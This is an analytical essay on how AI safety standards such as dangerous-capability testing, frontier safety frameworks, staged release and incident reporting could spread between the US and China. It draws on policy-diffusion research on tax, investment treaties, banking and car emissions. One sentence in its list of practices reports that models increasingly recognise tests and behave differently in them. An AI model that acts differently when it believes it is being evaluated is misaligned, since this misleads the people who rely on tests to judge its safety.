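# How AI Safety Standards Could Spread Between Rival States

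## What does it mean for an AI safety standard to spread between rival states?

Policy diffusion occurs when one state's choice of a policy changes the chance that another state adopts it. Political scientists have traced it in tax law, pensions, smoking bans and election monitoring, and some cases are clear. In *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of this research, Gilardi (2012) describes how Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so literally that the Venezuelan law cited the Mexican constitution and blacklisted Venezuela, which had been on Mexico's list.

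Safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) could spread through the same process. The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and an accident or a misused system in one country could hurt people in the other, so a good safety rule is more useful if both adopt it. But each regards the other as a rival. Research on diffusion developed largely around economic and social policy, where governments seldom had to consider whether a good idea came from an enemy.

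### Three kinds of standard and four practices

An AI safety standard is a law, technical standard or company practice meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them.

Laws are binding. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets safety requirements for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 requires developers to be transparent about their safety plans and about incidents. China also has binding rules on content, data, labelling and incident handling for companies that offer AI services to the public, and some of these companies must complete security assessments. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the stated scope of China's rules excludes research and internal uses. A technical standard is a written specification of how to do something, such as run a test or manage a risk, and it usually binds nobody until a law or contract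 refers to it. Company practice is whatever developers do voluntarily.

Practices move between these layers. Developers began publishing safety plans voluntarily in 2023, and California later set legal transparency requirements for such plans. A practice that companies follow voluntarily in one country could likewise become a regulation in another.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes all four practices that recur in the debate. It reviews the science, and its advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China.

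- Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model has knowledge or skills that could do great damage, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Testers set the model questions and tasks, or employ a "red team" that plays the attacker. Models increasingly recognise a test as a test and behave differently in it, so a clean result does not prove that a model is safe.
- A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan that ties such tests to set safeguards. Its core is a series of if-then commitments. If a model can give novices real help in making a biological weapon, for example, then the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025.
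- Staged release means giving a model to a small group of users first, or offering it only through a controlled online service, so that the developer can still step in when something goes wrong.
- Incident reporting means recording cases in which AI has caused harm, directly or indirectly, and sharing them with authorities or other developers.

### Four reasons to follow another state

The standard definition of diffusion comes from *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), which opens a set of studies on the spread of free markets and democracy. Diffusion occurs when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries", sometimes through international organisations or private actors. Gilardi stresses that diffusion is a process and not a result. States can influence one another without growing more alike, and a government may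 study a foreign policy closely and decide against it.

He also extends the idea beyond national governments, which matters for AI because companies do so much of the safety work. City smoking bans built momentum for a state-wide law in American states with professionalised legislatures, but reduced the pressure for one in other states. Voluntary testing by AI laboratories could plausibly have either effect on government rules.

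Most researchers now group the routes of diffusion into four mechanisms, and each supplies a different reason for adopting.

Under competition, a state adopts a policy because another state's policy has changed its payoffs. Tax is the textbook case. Every country might prefer higher rates, but once a neighbour cuts its own, a country that keeps its rates high loses investment. Simmons and colleagues have in mind competition for capital and export sales. Rival states also compete for military and technological position, and the term here covers both kinds of competition. Competition can raise standards as well as lower them, since exporters who must already meet a strict foreign rule may want the same rule at home.

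Learning happens when another state's experience changes what a government believes a policy does. Italy's smoking ban went smoothly even though the country had no great reputation for enforcing rules, and a leading Swiss newspaper concluded that Switzerland would manage one easily. Governments can also learn the wrong thing. Chile's 1981 pension privatisation impressed its neighbours partly because savings rose, but the rise later turned out to have mainly other causes.

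In emulation, a state adopts a policy because the policy has come to mark a respectable or modern state, largely regardless of its effects. For example, governments that Amnesty International criticises for abusing human rights still sign human rights treaties.

Under coercion, a state adopts a policy because a stronger actor attaches penalties or rewards to the choice. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends on condition of economic reform, and the EU requires new members to adopt its laws. Gilardi would prefer to leave coercion out of the definition because he sees diffusion as a process between equals, whereas conditions are imposed from above. He includes it because much of the literature does. His objection has some force here, since neither the United States nor China has the kind of power over the other that the IMF has over a borrower. But one could still pressure the other to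 adopt a standard, and that possibility is too obvious to ignore.

The mechanisms overlap. A borrower that opens its markets under an IMF programme may be giving in to the Fund or may have come to share its idea of sound policy, and Simmons and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate. Learning also gradually becomes emulation when a government stops examining results and copies the policies of countries it considers similar.

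### When similar rules are not diffusion

Governments can adopt similar policies without copying each other when each responds alone to the same problem, such as air pollution or an ageing population. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) calls this independent problem-solving and compares it to people opening their umbrellas at the same moment in a rainstorm. If criminals start using two states' AI models to break into computers, both states might write similar rules without either knowing about the other's. Diffusion researchers treat independent problem-solving as the default explanation, which they have to rule out before they can claim that one state influenced another.

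States may also adopt similar rules because they have signed an agreement and owe each other compliance. Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, reserve the word "diffusion" for *uncoordinated* interdependence, which excludes such cases. In November 2024, for instance, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If both militaries now follow that rule, the agreement is the natural explanation. The distinction is less clear in practice, because negotiators also pick up ideas from each other.

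Sometimes rival states' policies are similar only in wording, so a shared vocabulary is weak evidence of a shared rule. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI policy texts from the United States, the EU and China from 2023 to 2025. All three use words such as "safety" and "risk", but the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as social and technical infrastructure for the state to govern.

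### What rivalry changes

A rival state is one that expects future conflict with another and counts the other's gains as its own losses. Scholars define the term differently. *Strategic Rivalries* (Echevarria 2026) reports one definition that requires only competition and an expectation of future conflict. A fuller definition, from the political scientist William Thompson, requires that the states see their relationship as more adversarial than cooperative, that each can challenge the other, and that their recurring disputes could turn military. The United States and China fit both definitions.

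Rivalry makes diffusion harder in at least three ways. Dreyer (2014) notes in *Perceptions of Rivalry* that rivals can mistrust each other. This mistrust weakens learning in particular. If an American laboratory warns that its tests found something alarming, officials in Beijing may wonder whether the warning is meant to slow China down.

States also fear losing a lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a view common to both American parties, that the country must not lose the AI race or let regulation hamper its ability to outcompete China. Some safety techniques also improve performance. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of training a model on human feedback. A state that shares such a technique may strengthen its opponent.

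The last obstacle is secrecy. Tests of whether an AI model can help with biological or nuclear weapons draw on sensitive national security information, so a rival may never see the results it most needs. Bucknall and colleagues add that joint work could let one side plant a hidden weakness in shared infrastructure.

Rivals can still influence each other, because they share some dangers and each may gain when the other has fewer accidents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides benefited, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

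"Rival" describes a relationship between two states, while "authoritarian" describes how one state governs its own people. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, an annual rating of political systems, classes both China and Saudi Arabia as closed autocracies. *Closing the Gap between Threat and Rival*, an American military analysis, lists only China, Russia and Iran as current rivals of the United States. China's rival, the United States, is an electoral democracy. Some scholars also count Japan and the United States as economic rivals in the 1970s and 1980s, though they are a borderline case because they posed so little military threat to each other.

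Confusing autocracy with rivalry leads to bad inferences. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has published a frontier safety framework with four levels of risk. This suggests that autocratic government does not rule out such a framework, but it provides very little evidence about whether a state would adopt one from a country it expects to fight.

### How deep adoption goes

Depth of adoption is how fully a state has adopted a standard. The shallowest level is a public commitment, such as a pledge or a signed declaration. The next is a written rule, such as a law or a company's own framework, that sets out specific duties. The deepest is observed practice, where outsiders can see that developers run tests, hold back releases and report incidents as the standard requires. A laboratory can skip a level, for example by testing its models for years without any written rule.

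Decoupling is a lasting gap between the standard a state adopts on paper and what it does. A temporary gap does not count, because every new rule takes time to put into effect. Simmons and colleagues cite a study of treaties in which states guaranteed welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but welfare spending then rose only in developed countries. The others lacked the money, so the gap need not have been due to bad faith. Holzinger and Knill make the general point that the adoption of a programme is a poor predictor of its implementation.

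For AI, the gap between what developers promise and what they do is hard to measure in any country. Bengio and colleagues report that companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and that no standardised external audits of frontier safety frameworks exist. A fair comparison would set Chinese practice against American practice rather than American promises, and documents alone are not enough to make it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an analysis of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents. The analysis found that American laboratories define and test for dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not yet adopted it systematically. This is better evidence of what laboratories have written down than of what they do.

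### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory in California finishes a model in March and delays its release for eight weeks to test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. It publishes its reasons and some of the test results. In November, a laboratory in Beijing delays its new model for six weeks and gives a similar explanation.

The order of events doesn't show which of the explanations above is right, because it fits all of them. Researchers could look for statistical patterns if there were hundreds of adoptions, but with a single pair they have to rely on what Gilardi calls process tracing, which means gathering documents, dates and testimony until some "smoking gun" supports one explanation over the others.

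Competition could explain the Beijing laboratory's delay in two ways. Foreign buyers might have begun asking for test results after March. If so, the laboratory's sales staff would have reported lost contracts, and Chinese laboratories that sell to the same buyers should have delayed too, while those that sell only at home should not have. Alternatively, the American delay may have let the Beijing laboratory wait without falling as far behind. Its delay should then shrink once the American laboratory speeds up again.

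If a standard spread through learning, the technical work should show it. Engineers in Beijing would have read the American results, discussed them and perhaps repeated the tests on their own model. They would probably have changed the parts that worked badly. A test that uncovered a real danger ought also to persuade more people than one that found nothing.

In a case of emulation, the laboratory would instead take more care over the announcement than the tests. The delay might come just before an international summit, after several other well-known laboratories had done the same, and the statement might borrow their wording. A release date fixed in advance, whatever the tests found, would be a telling sign of emulation and an early hint of decoupling.

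According to Simmons and colleagues, to show coercion a researcher has to identify the actor applying the pressure, establish that this actor wanted the policy, and find the channel it used. For AI safety standards, the channel might be an export licence for advanced chips, granted on condition that laboratories test their models before release. Only laboratories that depended on those chips would comply, and they might stop delaying releases for testing if the licence lapsed.

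The Beijing laboratory's tests might be a coincidence. It might have planned them in January, before the American delay, or a domestic regulator might have demanded them after an incident in China. In either case, the test design would probably owe little to California's. The laboratory might also have been short of computing power and cited safety as a better excuse. A negotiated agreement would be the easiest explanation to identify if either side published the text. If neither did, the next evidence to look for would be matching dates and a record of meetings.

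Several of these could be true at once. The chip licence might have prompted the first delay, and the test results might then have persuaded the engineers to keep testing.

Much of this evidence would also be unavailable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* observes that internal policy deliberations in Beijing are opaque, so scholars have to infer intent from public messaging and successive revisions of rules. This probably skews the record. A laboratory or ministry that gave in to foreign pressure has little reason to announce it, and one that learned from an American competitor may prefer to present the idea as its own. Evidence of emulation is the most likely to be public, because emulation works only if others see it.

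## How do researchers tell the mechanisms apart, and what did they find for economic policy?

Researchers studying a single pair of laboratories have to rely on documents and testimony, but economic policy gives them many more cases to study. In the late twentieth century, dozens of governments opened their financial systems, signed investment treaties and passed competition laws, usually on known dates. Researchers can compare hundreds of these decisions and test which governments' earlier choices best predict who adopts a policy next.

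Researchers still have to rule out independent choice, and an S-shaped adoption curve is not enough to do that. Simmons and colleagues show that privatisation, financial openness and democracy all spread along such a curve during the 1980s and 1990s. Adoption was hesitant at first, then rapid, and then levelled off. But a worldwide fall in transport and communication costs could have pushed many governments in the same direction at around the same time.

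### The standard test, step by step

The researcher first makes an entry for each state in each year until that state adopts the policy. Each entry records conditions that might lead the state to act on its own, such as its income, growth rate and type of government, along with pressures that affect all states at once.

Researchers then assign weights for how much each other state should matter if a particular mechanism is at work. To test competition, a researcher might give the most weight to countries that sell to the same export markets. For emulation, the weights should reflect shared religion, language or colonial history, and for learning, they should favour countries whose economies did well after adopting the policy. For coercion, the weights could link states that depend on the same lender, though some studies just record whether a state is using IMF credit. Gilardi regards the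 choice of weights as the crucial step because it makes a theory about influence measurable.

A common model of the yearly chance *p* that state *i* adopts is:

logit(p) = a + bX + r·Σ w_ij·y_j

Here y_j is 1 if state *j* had adopted by the previous year and 0 otherwise, and w_ij is the weight of state *j* for state *i*. If the weights add up to 1, the sum is the weighted share of state *i*'s peers that had already adopted. Researchers call this sum a spatial lag, although the "distance" between two countries can be commercial or cultural as well as geographical. X stands for the domestic conditions and common pressures, b for their effects, and a for the starting level. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and using it keeps *p* between 0 and 1.

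Researchers look mainly at r. If r is clearly above zero even with X in the model, adoption by those particular peers helps predict adoption by state *i*, which supports the mechanism behind the weights. Researchers can then try other weights, or put several sums into one model, and see which predicts best.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a state has three peers, B, C and D, and that trade competition gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Domestic conditions put the baseline logit at −3, or about a 4.7% chance of adoption each year. B and D have adopted and C has not, so the state's exposure is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. If r is 1.2, the logit rises by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, to −2.16, and the yearly chance rises to about 10.3%. Over ten years with no other changes, this exposure would raise the chance of adopting at some point from about 38% to 66%.

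Now suppose that cultural ties matter instead, and that C is the closest cultural peer, with a weight of 0.8 against 0.1 each for B and D. The same two adoptions now give an exposure of 0.2, and with the same r the yearly chance of adoption is about 6%. The two theories therefore predict different adoption rates from the same history. If states in this position adopt at a rate of around 10% a year, the trade weights fit better.

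The test depends on that difference. If B were both the main trade competitor and the closest cultural peer, the two sets of weights would be similar and no statistical method could separate their effects.

### Financial and trade openness

Simmons and Elkins (2004), in *The Globalization of Liberalization*, applied this approach to 182 countries' rules on the current account (chiefly payments for trade), the capital account (flows of investment) and the exchange rate. They tracked new restrictions as well as liberalisation, so they could detect influence in both directions.

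The researchers built a separate spatial lag for each kind of tie, including trade competition, shared language and membership of the same trade agreements. To identify trade competitors, they measured how similar two countries' export destinations were. According to Gilardi's summary of the results, a country was significantly more likely to change its policy if similar changes had occurred among its competitors for capital, among countries with the same dominant religion, or among countries with high economic growth. These patterns held after the researchers controlled for domestic conditions and outside political pressure.

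The three results fit competition, emulation and learning respectively, but the religious one is open to dispute. A finance minister might follow a country with the same religion out of a sense of kinship, or because its economy and institutions are similar enough to make its experience informative.

### Investment treaties

In a bilateral investment treaty, two governments promise to protect each other's investors. Most early treaties were between a rich country, the source of the investment, and a poor one that hoped to receive it. The host country gives up a lot, because an investor who believes it has broken the treaty can go to international arbitration without any government's permission. One such case cost the Czech Republic $350 million.

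It is therefore puzzling that these treaties became so popular, especially since developing countries had campaigned together at the United Nations against strict rules on compensation for seized property. Governments rarely signed more than twenty of the treaties a year before the mid-1980s, but they averaged more than a hundred a year in the 1990s.

*Competing for Capital* (Elkins, Guzman and Simmons, 2006) attributes this to competition. Host countries might all be better off if they all refused to sign, but a host that signs alone may draw investment away from similar countries. Caribbean governments agreed on guidelines to limit what they would concede, and Jamaica then signed a string of treaties that broke those guidelines.

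To test the theory, they followed pairs of countries from 1958 to the start of 2000, leaving out pairs in which both were rich. They used a Cox model, which is related to the model above and estimates how much each factor multiplies the rate of signing. This multiplier is called a hazard ratio, and a value above 1 means faster signing. Their spatial lag was the average number of treaties that other hosts had in force, with more weight on closer competitors. They measured competition in three ways.

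| Who counts as a competitor | Hazard ratio for one more treaty in competitors' average |
|---|---|
| Countries that export to the same markets | 1.05 |
| Countries that export similar products | 1.11 |
| Countries with similar education and infrastructure | 1.04 |

All three effects were statistically significant. They look small because each is the effect of a single extra treaty. If the average among competitors rose by ten treaties, a ratio of 1.11 would imply that a country signs at nearly three times its previous rate, and a ratio of 1.04 would imply about one and a half times.

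Evidence from mining and oil helps to separate competition from coercion. Investors cannot move a mine, so a host government can easily change the terms once they have built it. If powerful investor countries were driving the treaties, they should have pushed hardest where their companies had most to lose, and resource exporters should have signed at a higher rate. If competition were driving the treaties, resource exporters should have signed at a lower rate because they have fewer rivals for investment. Few countries have bauxite to mine, while almost any country can host a shoe factory. Countries that depended more on exports of fuel and metals signed at a lower rate, with a hazard ratio of about 0.73.

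Elkins and colleagues found some support for learning. For each year, they estimated how strongly treaties were associated with incoming investment, using only figures that officials could have seen. Through the 1970s and most of the 1980s, the apparent benefit was zero or negative. By 1990, each treaty was associated with extra investment worth about 0.05% of national income, or about 2.5% for a country with fifty treaties. Governments signed more readily when the apparent benefit was larger. They showed little tendency to follow countries with the same religion, language or colonial past.

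Countries that drew on IMF credit also signed investment treaties more often, but this is weak evidence of coercion. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons suggest that governments willing to accept IMF obligations may simply be more interested in investment treaties too, in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the larger project that includes this study.

Competition does not explain some investment treaties. A French-funded round of talks in 2001 produced 42 treaties, many between poor, heavily indebted African countries with little capital to invest in each other. *Cooperative Autocracies* (2018) presents evidence that investment treaties help leaders stay in power, and do so more in autocracies than in democracies. An autocrat might therefore have a domestic reason to want such a treaty, whatever neighbouring countries had done.

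### Competition laws

Competition laws forbid practices such as price-fixing between companies. About twenty countries had one in 1980, and more than a hundred did by 2006. *The International Diffusion of Competition Laws* (2010) set out to test all four mechanisms against each other, using newly collected data on adoption from 1955 to 2009. Buthe and Minhas (2015) also used spatial lags, for the years 1961 to 2013. They coded what the laws contained, built weights for neighbours, allies and partners in trade agreements, and separately measured how much a country relied on exports to the EU.

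Bradford and Chilton (2022) found that the spread of antitrust laws from 1958 to 2010 followed the same pattern as trade. Two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart, much as gravity depends on mass and distance.

This gravity pattern makes pure coincidence less plausible but does little to identify a mechanism, because a large economy nearby is at once a competitor, a source of lessons, a possible model and a partner that can attach conditions to trade. Nicholson suggests coercion in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, since the push to adopt competition laws appeared related to guidelines that supranational bodies imposed. The evidence for competition as the mechanism is therefore considerably stronger for investment treaties than for competition laws.

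### How the four mechanisms compared

The treaty study was part of a project that Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett led. The project began as a set of journal articles in 2006 and became a book in 2008. Different teams examined seven policies and tried to test the mechanisms against each other. The table gives their main results as Garrett and colleagues describe them. A dash means the chapter reports no clear result.

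| Policy | Competition | Learning | Emulation | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax reform (rich countries) | Strong | Ruled out | – | None |
| Investment treaties | Strong | Some | Little | Link to IMF loans, cause unclear |
| Opening to foreign capital | Strong among rich countries | Some, from regional growth | Anti-capitalist ideas slowed it | Through EU membership, not the IMF |
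| Cutting public employment (rich countries) | Little | One-sided | Strong | None |
| Privatisation | Little | Ruled out | Strong | Link to IMF loans, cause unclear |
| Democracy | None | From neighbours | – | Role for regional powers |
| Women's rights treaty | None | Not tested | Strong | None from the IMF |

Garrett and colleagues found strong support for competition and emulation, but concluded that neither coercion nor learning was "particularly important". Competition mattered where investors could see a direct link between a policy and their returns. After the United States cut its corporate tax rates and closed loopholes in 1986, for example, other rich countries followed to keep investment. Investors had much less reason to care whether a government cut its own workforce, because economists had struggled to show that this made an economy more productive.

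The researchers found emulation where they had not expected it. Countries with more American-trained economists were more likely to privatise state companies. The team that found this link still saw an effect after accounting for the possibility that governments that already wanted to privatise had hired economists who agreed with them.

The conclusion about learning is less certain than the summary suggests, because some form of learning appears in four of the seven rows. Garrett and colleagues use a strict definition, under which a government learns only if it responds to evidence that a policy worked. Rich countries did not meet that definition on tax, because they copied the American reform despite evidence that it would not work for them. They met it only partly on public employment, where evidence that cuts had helped other economies encouraged further cuts, but evidence that larger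 public sectors were good for growth had no comparable effect. Governments seem to have noticed mainly the evidence that fitted what most economists already believed.

Using a different measure can also change the answer. Gilardi describes later work by the political scientist Covadonga Meseguer, who modelled how officials would revise their beliefs about growth based on results at home, in their region and worldwide. The modelled beliefs helped predict market reforms, though better for some policies than others.

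### Where the test can mislead

Similar countries often face similar shocks. If the price of coffee collapsed, coffee exporters might all seek foreign investment in the same year. Because these countries also compete with one another in trade, researchers using the model could mistake their response to the same shock for influence.

Researchers usually respond by giving each country and each year its own baseline. The yearly baselines account for shocks that hit every country, and the country baselines account for lasting national differences. Gilardi cites a warning that this doesn't solve every problem, partly because the country baselines capture differences in the level of a policy but not in how it changes. Neither set of baselines would remove the coffee shock, because it hits only some countries in some years. Elkins and colleagues included as many domestic factors as they could and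 used competitors' treaties from the year before, but they concede that their estimates of influence may still be slightly too high.

The same difficulty affects research on AI policy. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared public registers listing the AI systems that governments use. They tested whether registers launched within two years of each other asked for more similar information than registers launched further apart, and shuffled the launch dates to see what chance alone could produce. They found no significant convergence. They add that similarity between registers would not have proved diffusion. To identify a mechanism, a researcher needs evidence of a relationship between adopters, such as a borrowed template or technical assistance.

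Researchers usually separate learning from emulation by including a measure of results, since only a government that learns should respond to whether the policy worked. But they then have to guess which results officials looked at. The team that studied capital controls assumed that officials looked at their own region, while Elkins and colleagues assumed that officials looked at the whole world. Other governments may also admire a country with fast growth, in which case learning and emulation still predict much the same thing.

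Another weakness in the records is that most studies date adoption from a legal text, which may not be in force. Elkins and colleagues count a treaty from its signature because, they reason, most treaties are later ratified and investors react to the signing. But by the late 1990s Brazil had signed ten investment treaties, and none had entered into force.

For competition law the gap is probably wider. Nicholson scored countries by which antitrust provisions their laws contained, and he warns that the highest scores do not necessarily mean the strongest laws. *When Is IO Membership Just Cheap Talk* (2020) notes that many countries better known for corruption and weak administration than for the rule of law have adopted competition law, which is unlikely to work as intended there. For labour rights, Gilardi similarly reports that countries tend to strengthen their protections when their trading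 partners protect workers well, but that the effect is larger for laws than for workplace practice. Most estimates of diffusion therefore describe written rules and may overstate how far practice has changed.

Case tracing can fill some of these gaps. The political scientist Kurt Weyland, whose work Gilardi describes, concluded that World Bank pressure could not account for a wave of pension reforms in Latin America. The reforms followed the Bank's advice closely enough to suggest coercion, but even weak countries that needed its money departed from its recommendations on important points. In Paraguay, the evidence points to more than one mechanism. Garrett and colleagues report that Brazil's influence played a part in the move to democracy in the late 1980s, and that Paraguay's military leaders also learned from their neighbours that giving up power need not lead to bloodshed or destroy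 the ruling party.

But a few cases cannot show how common a mechanism is, and researchers tend to choose cases in which a policy did spread. Combining case studies with statistical analysis is more convincing. Bradford and Chilton, for example, followed their statistical analysis with detailed histories of antitrust law in Australia, Colombia and Russia.

### Hardly any rivals in the data

The largest limitation of this research for AI safety standards is which policies and countries it covers. Most of it concerns market reforms, and "competitors" are countries that export similar goods, as Brazil and its Latin American neighbours did in the 1960s and 1970s. Few such countries expect to fight each other. The studies of tax and public employment cover only rich countries, most of which were American allies.

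Few studies record whether the earlier adopter was a rival. Buthe and Minhas give weight to allies, but this cannot distinguish an enemy from a distant country with which a state has no quarrel. Elkins and colleagues also include alliances, but only between the two countries that might sign a treaty, not between a host country and the competitors it may be copying.

The research on capital controls comes closest to testing how governments respond to a rival's policy. It found that strong support for Communist parties around the world made governments less likely to open their economies to foreign capital. Ideological opposition can evidently slow the spread of a policy. But the research measured the general climate of opinion, so it cannot show how a government reacts when an enemy adopts a policy first.

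In the invented example above, if B, the peer with a weight of 0.6, were an enemy whose choices the state ignored, the state's exposure would fall from 0.7 to 0.1 and its yearly chance of adopting from 10.3% to about 5.3%. If the state deliberately rejected whatever B did, the chance could fall below the 4.7% baseline. If it feared falling behind B, the chance could be higher than 10.3%. A single r, estimated mostly from countries on reasonable terms with one another, cannot show which of these responses is most realistic. Research on diffusion among authoritarian states provides some evidence, but estimating the effect of rivalry would require a separate r for rivals and enough rival pairs to measure it.

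## When does competition reward a rival state for adopting a safety rule?

Research on market reforms cannot show how a state responds when a rival adopts a policy first, but we can work out when the state would benefit from following. A rival's safety rule can make a similar rule at home more attractive or less.

### A small payoff model

The model below is only an illustration. It uses invented numbers, and its letters have different meanings from those in the last section.

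Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to test new AI models for dangerous capabilities before release. Testing brings a benefit *b*, such as fewer accidents or more trust from buyers, and uses money, computing power and time worth *c*. A state that tests while its rival does not also loses *r*, because the rival can use the delay to get ahead. A state therefore gets *b* − *c* if both test and *b* − *c* − *r* if it tests alone.

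| How the practice spreads | b, c, r | Both adopt | This state adopts alone | Only the rival adopts | Neither adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 5, 2, 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| With assurance | 3, 2, 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Through agreement or pressure | 1, 2, 2 | 2 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

If b is greater than c + r, a state gains from testing even if no other state does it, so the practice can spread without help.

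If b is greater than c but less than c + r, both states would like to test but neither wants to go first. Each needs assurance that the other will follow, which it could get by checking what the other's laboratories are doing. Penalties are unnecessary because a state that expects its rival to test does better by testing too.

If b is less than c, a state loses more by testing than it gains, whatever its rival does. Both states may still be better off if both test, provided each is safer when the other tests. The bottom row of the table assumes that this extra safety is worth 3. Both states then prefer both testing to neither testing, but each does best if only its rival tests. An enforceable agreement or outside pressure could get both to test.

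A state that would test its models whatever its rival did is acting independently, which is not diffusion. Competition spreads a practice only when someone else's choice changes a state's payoff from adopting it. For example, a large foreign market that shuts out untested models raises b, and a rival that starts testing removes r.

Rivalry can also make cooperation harder in the middle case. The table assumes that a state gains nothing when its rival slows down alone, but rivals count each other's losses as gains. If staying out while the other state tests were worth 2, a state would prefer that to joining in, which is worth only 1. Assurance that its rival will test would then no longer be enough to persuade it to join.

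### Rules that banks copied and rules they resisted

Financial regulators faced similar choices in the 1980s and 1990s. In *The International Politics of Harmonization*, Simmons (2001) considers what happens when a dominant financial centre, mainly the United States, changes a rule for domestic reasons. The outcome depends on whether foreign regulators have an incentive to copy the rule and on how much harm the centre suffers if they don't.

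Bank capital rules require banks to hold enough capital to absorb losses. After a domestic banking crisis in the 1980s, American regulators agreed on a common approach with the Bank of England, and central bankers from the Group of Ten (G-10) rich countries adopted guidelines in December 1987. The United States cared about foreign rules because a weak foreign bank could pass its problems on to American ones. But it hardly needed to pressure other countries to follow, because a bank from a country with lax rules looked like a risky partner. In 1994, all 129 countries in a survey had some form of capital requirement, and 92% reported weighting assets by risk, as the G-10 guidelines did. Simmons acknowledges that these figures may be exaggerated and leaves open how well countries would implement the rules.

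Competition discouraged states from adopting rules against money laundering. When American banks must report large cash deposits, a foreign bank that promises secrecy becomes more attractive to anyone with money to hide. Bankers in Liechtenstein complained that even a mild duty to report suspicious activity threatened their country's competitiveness. By 1986, only the United States had made money laundering a crime, and other countries followed largely under political pressure. Few of them copied the American requirement to report all cash transactions above $10,000.

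Accounting rules spread with very little political effort. The United States suffered little harm if foreign companies kept their books differently, but it required any company listed on an American stock exchange to use American rules. Switching could make a company look much less profitable. Daimler-Benz's 1993 profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion under American rules. Other European companies still adopted the rules to reach American investors.

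AI safety has elements of both banking cases. A hospital buying a diagnostic system might treat good test results as a sign of quality, much as banks do with capital. But if most developers train their models to refuse to help with hacking, a model that does help becomes more valuable to criminals, as secrecy did in Liechtenstein. Market incentives are therefore more likely to spread practices that reassure ordinary customers than practices that turn some customers away.

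Simmons's argument also assumes a centre so large that others must adapt to it. At the time, about 85% of the world's currency trades involved the dollar. Neither the United States nor China is that dominant in AI, and each is trying to avoid depending on the other.

### The California and Brussels effects

Rival states might both adapt to the standards of a large market that belongs to neither of them. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for the way strict product standards in a large, rich market can raise standards elsewhere. *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa, 2013) describes how this happened with cars. California limited exhaust emissions, and carmakers that wanted to keep selling there had to develop cleaner engines. Once they had the technology, they pressed their own governments for similar limits, which would handicap local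 competitors that lacked it.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford distinguishes two forms of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules everywhere because they want access to the EU market, and de jure when other states write similar rules into law. The de facto effect does not necessarily lead to the de jure one.

Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) gives five conditions for the de facto effect. The market must be large, and its regulators must have the expertise and powers to enforce rules. They must also choose strict rules, since a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the others too. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to European consumers. Finally, making one version of a product for the whole world must be cheaper or easier for a company than making a special version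 for Europe.

### Car exhausts: the best-measured case

In 1970, the United States proposed the first comprehensive limits on car exhaust, which would cut emissions by 90%. Japan, arguably an economic rival at the time, soon tightened its own limits and enforced them in 1978, while the United States delayed its own until 1983. In Europe, Germany and Britain, which exported many cars, wanted to adopt the American limits, but France, which sold few cars in the United States, vetoed the proposal. By 2009, 67 countries, including 36 developing countries, had comparable limits, and none had ever repealed them.

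Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, tested whether exports explain this pattern. They graded the 2008 standards of up to 147 developing countries from 0 (weaker than Euro 1, the EU's first standard) to 4 (equivalent to Euro 4). They then built a spatial lag, the weighted sum described in the last section, which gave more weight to a foreign country's standard if the exporting country sold more cars and parts there.

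Countries that exported more to strict markets had stricter limits at home. A rise of one standard deviation in this measure raised the odds of a standard one step stricter by 90.2%. For a country with a 20% chance of reaching a given step, that would raise the chance to about 32%. A rise of one standard deviation in foreign investment in the country's car industry raised the odds by 44.7%.

The export result is the more reliable of the two. Perkins and Neumayer also followed countries from 1993 to 2008, using a separate baseline for each country and each year. Exports to strict markets still predicted stricter limits the following year, but foreign investment in the car industry did not. The investment data had many gaps, which may be why no link appeared.

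Saikawa reached a similar conclusion about countries' first comprehensive limits, using data on 129 countries from 1980 to 2000. Her estimate implies that the odds of adopting limits in a given year were about six times as high for a country that sent all its car exports to regulated markets as for one that sent none there. Countries with a weak position in the world car market were also more likely to adopt limits, which she attributes to exporters trying to stand out from their competitors. Foreign aid, her rough measure of coercion, had no clear effect. She found some support for emulation and learning, though she measured learning only by counting memberships of environmental organisations.

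Car emission standards seem to have imposed a tolerable cost on the industry. Franckx's review of the research found no discernible long-run harm to the industry's performance.

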